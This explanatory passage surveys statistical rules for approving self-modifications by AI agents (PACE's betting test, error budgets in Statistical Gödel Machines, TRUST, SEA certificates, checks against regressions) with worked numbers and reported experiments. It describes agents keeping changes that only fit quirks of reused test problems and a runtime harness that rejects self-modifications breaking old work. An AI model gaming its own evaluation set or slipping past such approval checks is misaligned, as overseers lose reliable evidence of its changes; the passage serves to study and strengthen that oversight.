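Even with no margin, a bad update can pass a test by chance. If a developer tests twenty harmful updates and has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one, it will accept one on average. Assuming the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Agents that modify themselves can propose hundreds of changes in a single run, and many keep any change that scores higher on a small set of test tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on the same data and reports whatever looks significant. Suppose an agent has 40 test problems, and a new version that is exactly as good as the current one gets a different result on eight of them. The new version will score higher 36% of the time by luck. After twenty such proposals, the agent will have accepted about seven useless changes. Reusing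 the same problems makes this worse, because the agent learns which edits raised the score and can adapt to quirks of those 40 problems.

An ordinary 5% significance test assumes that the tester decides in advance how many tasks to use. Someone who checks the result after every task, and stops as soon as it looks significant, will be wrong much more often than 5% of the time. PACE, ZayxShawn's method, avoids this with a betting game:

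1. The tester runs both versions on the same problems and ignores those on which both succeed or both fail.
2. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, at each remaining problem, bets half of it that the new version is the one that succeeded. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5.
3. If the wealth reaches 20, the agent adopts the new version. If the problems run out first, it keeps the old one.

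If the new version is no better, it wins at most half of these bets, so the average wealth can't grow beyond 1, whenever the tester stops. Wealth is never negative, so if it reached 20 in more than one run out of 20, the average would exceed 1. The chance of wrongly adopting the version is therefore at most 5%, even if the tester checks after every problem. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. With one loss, it takes ten wins.

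The fixed bet makes some improvements hard to detect. A version has to win about 63% of the disagreements for the wealth to grow in the long run. One that wins 60% of them is better than the old version but will usually fail the test, even with more data. A smaller bet would fix this, but large improvements would take longer to approve.

ZayxShawn tried PACE on small open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters that revised their own prompts for school mathematics problems, and checked the changes on 120 separate problems that the agents never used for their decisions. In one experiment, the prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was a large improvement. Agents that kept every change that raised their score made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these brought no improvement on the separate problems. With PACE, the agents made only the one useful change and needed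 about 18% fewer evaluations. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 74 points on average with PACE, compared with 54 without it, and its results varied much less between runs when it used PACE.

In a second experiment there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly. Agents that kept every change that raised their score made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. Agents using PACE made fewer than one change every two runs and stayed at about their original level. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well in both experiments, so the results are strong evidence for using a proper test but weaker evidence for PACE in particular. Each setting was also run only three to five times.

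PACE limits the chance of error for each proposal but not for the whole run. Its guarantee also doesn't cover cases where an agent uses the results on one set of problems to write its next proposal and then tests that proposal on the same set.

### An error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit on the chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement. Their method replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a statistical test, and divides a total error budget δ among the tests. One way to do this is to allow test number k an error probability of

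δ / (k(k + 1)).

These amounts add up to δ over infinitely many tests. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most δ whether or not the errors are independent.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a program adjusted the settings of a method for calculating integrals. When the program accepted any change that scored higher on eight tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one update that brought no improvement. With the statistical test, no run included such an update, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the program needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Giving every test the full 5% also produced no errors in these simulations and needed slightly fewer evaluations.

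In other simulations, the budget for the whole run reduced errors from 3–4% of runs to about 0.2%. Nearly all of the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the final results were worse because the stricter tests missed more real improvements. By the tenth test, an improvement that a test at the 5% level would have detected 29% of the time had less than a 5% chance of passing. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence from any one test has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of updates accepted over an endless run is finite. An agent under such a budget will eventually stop changing, even if it keeps finding improvements.

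One way to relax the budget is to limit the share of bad updates among those accepted, so that an agent with many good updates can afford an occasional mistake. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, do this with a method called TRUST, in which each accepted update makes the following tests less strict. They compared it with earlier rules on question answering and programming, using two language models and 30 rounds of proposals. These are averages over the six combinations of model and task:

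| Rule | Final gain, in points | Accepted updates that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three updates in total across all the runs, so they avoided mistakes mainly by rejecting updates. Accepting any update with a higher score worked surprisingly well and gave the best final result in two of the six combinations. Large improvements in these experiments made up for many bad updates, whereas in ZayxShawn's second experiment nothing offset them.

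TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than its results. Gao and colleagues set the margin at 10 points and allowed up to 30% of accepted updates to lose that much or more. An agent could therefore accept ten updates that each lost 9 points without breaking the guarantee. In the experiments, the average fall from an earlier peak was at most 0.27 points in any combination. TRUST also requires stronger evidence from test tasks that it has used before, but Gao and colleagues don't know how to determine from data how large this correction should be.

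An error budget for the whole run also gives a lower limit on the total gain. Cai and colleagues consider a series in which each adopted update has a lower limit on its gain, calculated before adoption. If the error probabilities of all the steps sum to at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β the total gain is at least the sum of these limits. For example, five adopted updates with a lower limit of 0.01 each would give a total gain of at least 0.05 with that probability. The steps needn't be independent, but the users' tasks have to stay the same.

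### Updates that change the tasks

Tasks often change because of the updates. A coding assistant that gets better at programming will attract more programming tasks, so each update is judged on a different mix of tasks from the last. In that case, even a criterion with no margin is no longer transitive.

Suppose the first version of an assistant scores 0.6 on both programming and writing, and users bring equal numbers of each task. The second version scores 0.8 on programming and 0.5 on writing, which raises the average from 0.60 to 0.65, so it passes. Programmers like it, and programming grows to 80% of tasks. A third version scores 0.9 on programming and 0.2 on writing. On the new mix it averages 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the second version, so it passes too. But on the original mix it averages only 0.55, so someone who still uses the assistant equally for both is worse off than with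 the first version, even though each update raised the average on the mix of tasks at the time.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tries to account for such shifts. Sengupta's system, SEA, builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. It records each decision, with the evidence and the share of the error budget spent, in a certificate that others can audit. For the shift in tasks, it borrows an assumption from research on performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict:

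shift in tasks ≤ s × size of the change in policy,

where s measures how strongly the tasks respond to the policy. The system widens the confidence interval for the gain to allow for this shift. If the shift could change the average by up to 0.02, a measured gain has to be reliably above 0.02 before the update passes.

The correction depends on a good estimate of s, which is hard to get before users have seen the update. Changes to prompts and tools have no natural size, so Sengupta estimates their effect from results in use. The underlying guarantees come from settings in which the tasks don't depend on the agent, and Sengupta treats it as an open conjecture that they still hold when the tasks do. On 52 software problems, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. But Sengupta left out the test for changes to prompts and tools in these live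 runs because it took too long, so they don't show how well the correction works.

A developer can partly avoid the problem by saving a sample of current tasks at each major version and testing every update on the old samples as well as the current one. In the example, testing the third version on the original mix would have revealed its loss.

### When a rule stops all improvement

An agent can also stop improving because its approval rule is too strict. The Two-Gate rule, which requires enough gain on old failures and little change on old successes, has a ceiling because it counts all of the permitted change as a possible loss. As the agent gets better, fewer failures remain, until even fixing all of them would not make up for that possible loss. Cai and colleagues show that the rule can approve an update only if

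J(old) < 1 − (1 − Z)·d − e,

where Z is the old agent's failure rate, d the permitted average change on old successes and e the combined error of the measurements. For tasks that are simply passed or failed, J(old) is 1 − Z, and the condition becomes J(old) < (1 − e)/(1 + d). With d at 0.05 and perfect measurements, the rule approves nothing once the agent solves 95.2% of its tasks. With e at 0.03, the ceiling drops to 92.4%.

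Cai and colleagues get past this ceiling by measuring how much each candidate actually loses on old successes. Their measured-loss rule approves an update if the average loss is below a limit and

gain from old failures − (1 − Z) × average loss on old successes > 0,

after allowing for error in each estimate. Suppose an agent solves 96% of its tasks, and an update fixes half of the remaining failures without breaking anything. Its gain is 0.02. With d at 0.05, the Two-Gate rule would need a gain of more than 0.96 × 0.05, or 0.048, and would reject the update. The measured-loss rule accepts it if the total allowance for error is below 0.02.

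Dropping the check on old successes altogether would be a mistake. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* that 211 of 383 rejected self-modifications had fixed what they targeted but broken something that used to work.

The measured-loss rule still requires much more testing as the agent approaches a perfect score. If an agent solves 99.9% of its tasks and an update fixes half of the rest, the gain is 0.05 percentage points. To be 95% sure that the update doesn't break as many tasks as it fixes, a tester needs to see the updated agent solve about 6,000 tasks that the old one solved, without a single failure.

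Cai and colleagues prove that no method can avoid rising costs in every case. Let u be the gap between the old agent's average and a perfect score, and suppose the tester has to distinguish an update that gains u/2 from one that loses u/2. In the hardest case, any method that approves the good update at least half the time, and a non-improving one at most an eighth of the time, needs an average of at least

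Z / (10u)

runs of the new agent to deal with the bad update. With Z at 0.2, this is only 2 runs when u is 0.01, but 200 when u is 0.0001. Practical tests need far more than this minimum, but it doubles whenever the gap halves, however cleverly the tester chooses the tasks. The theorem requires u to be no more than half of Z, so it applies when outputs that count as failures still earn partial credit.

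The number of runs grows much faster with the test that Cai and colleagues analyse for such cases. The number of tasks and the number of runs per task both grow roughly with 1/u², so halving the gap can require about 16 times as many runs. At some point, proving that an update is an improvement will take more resources than the improvement is worth.
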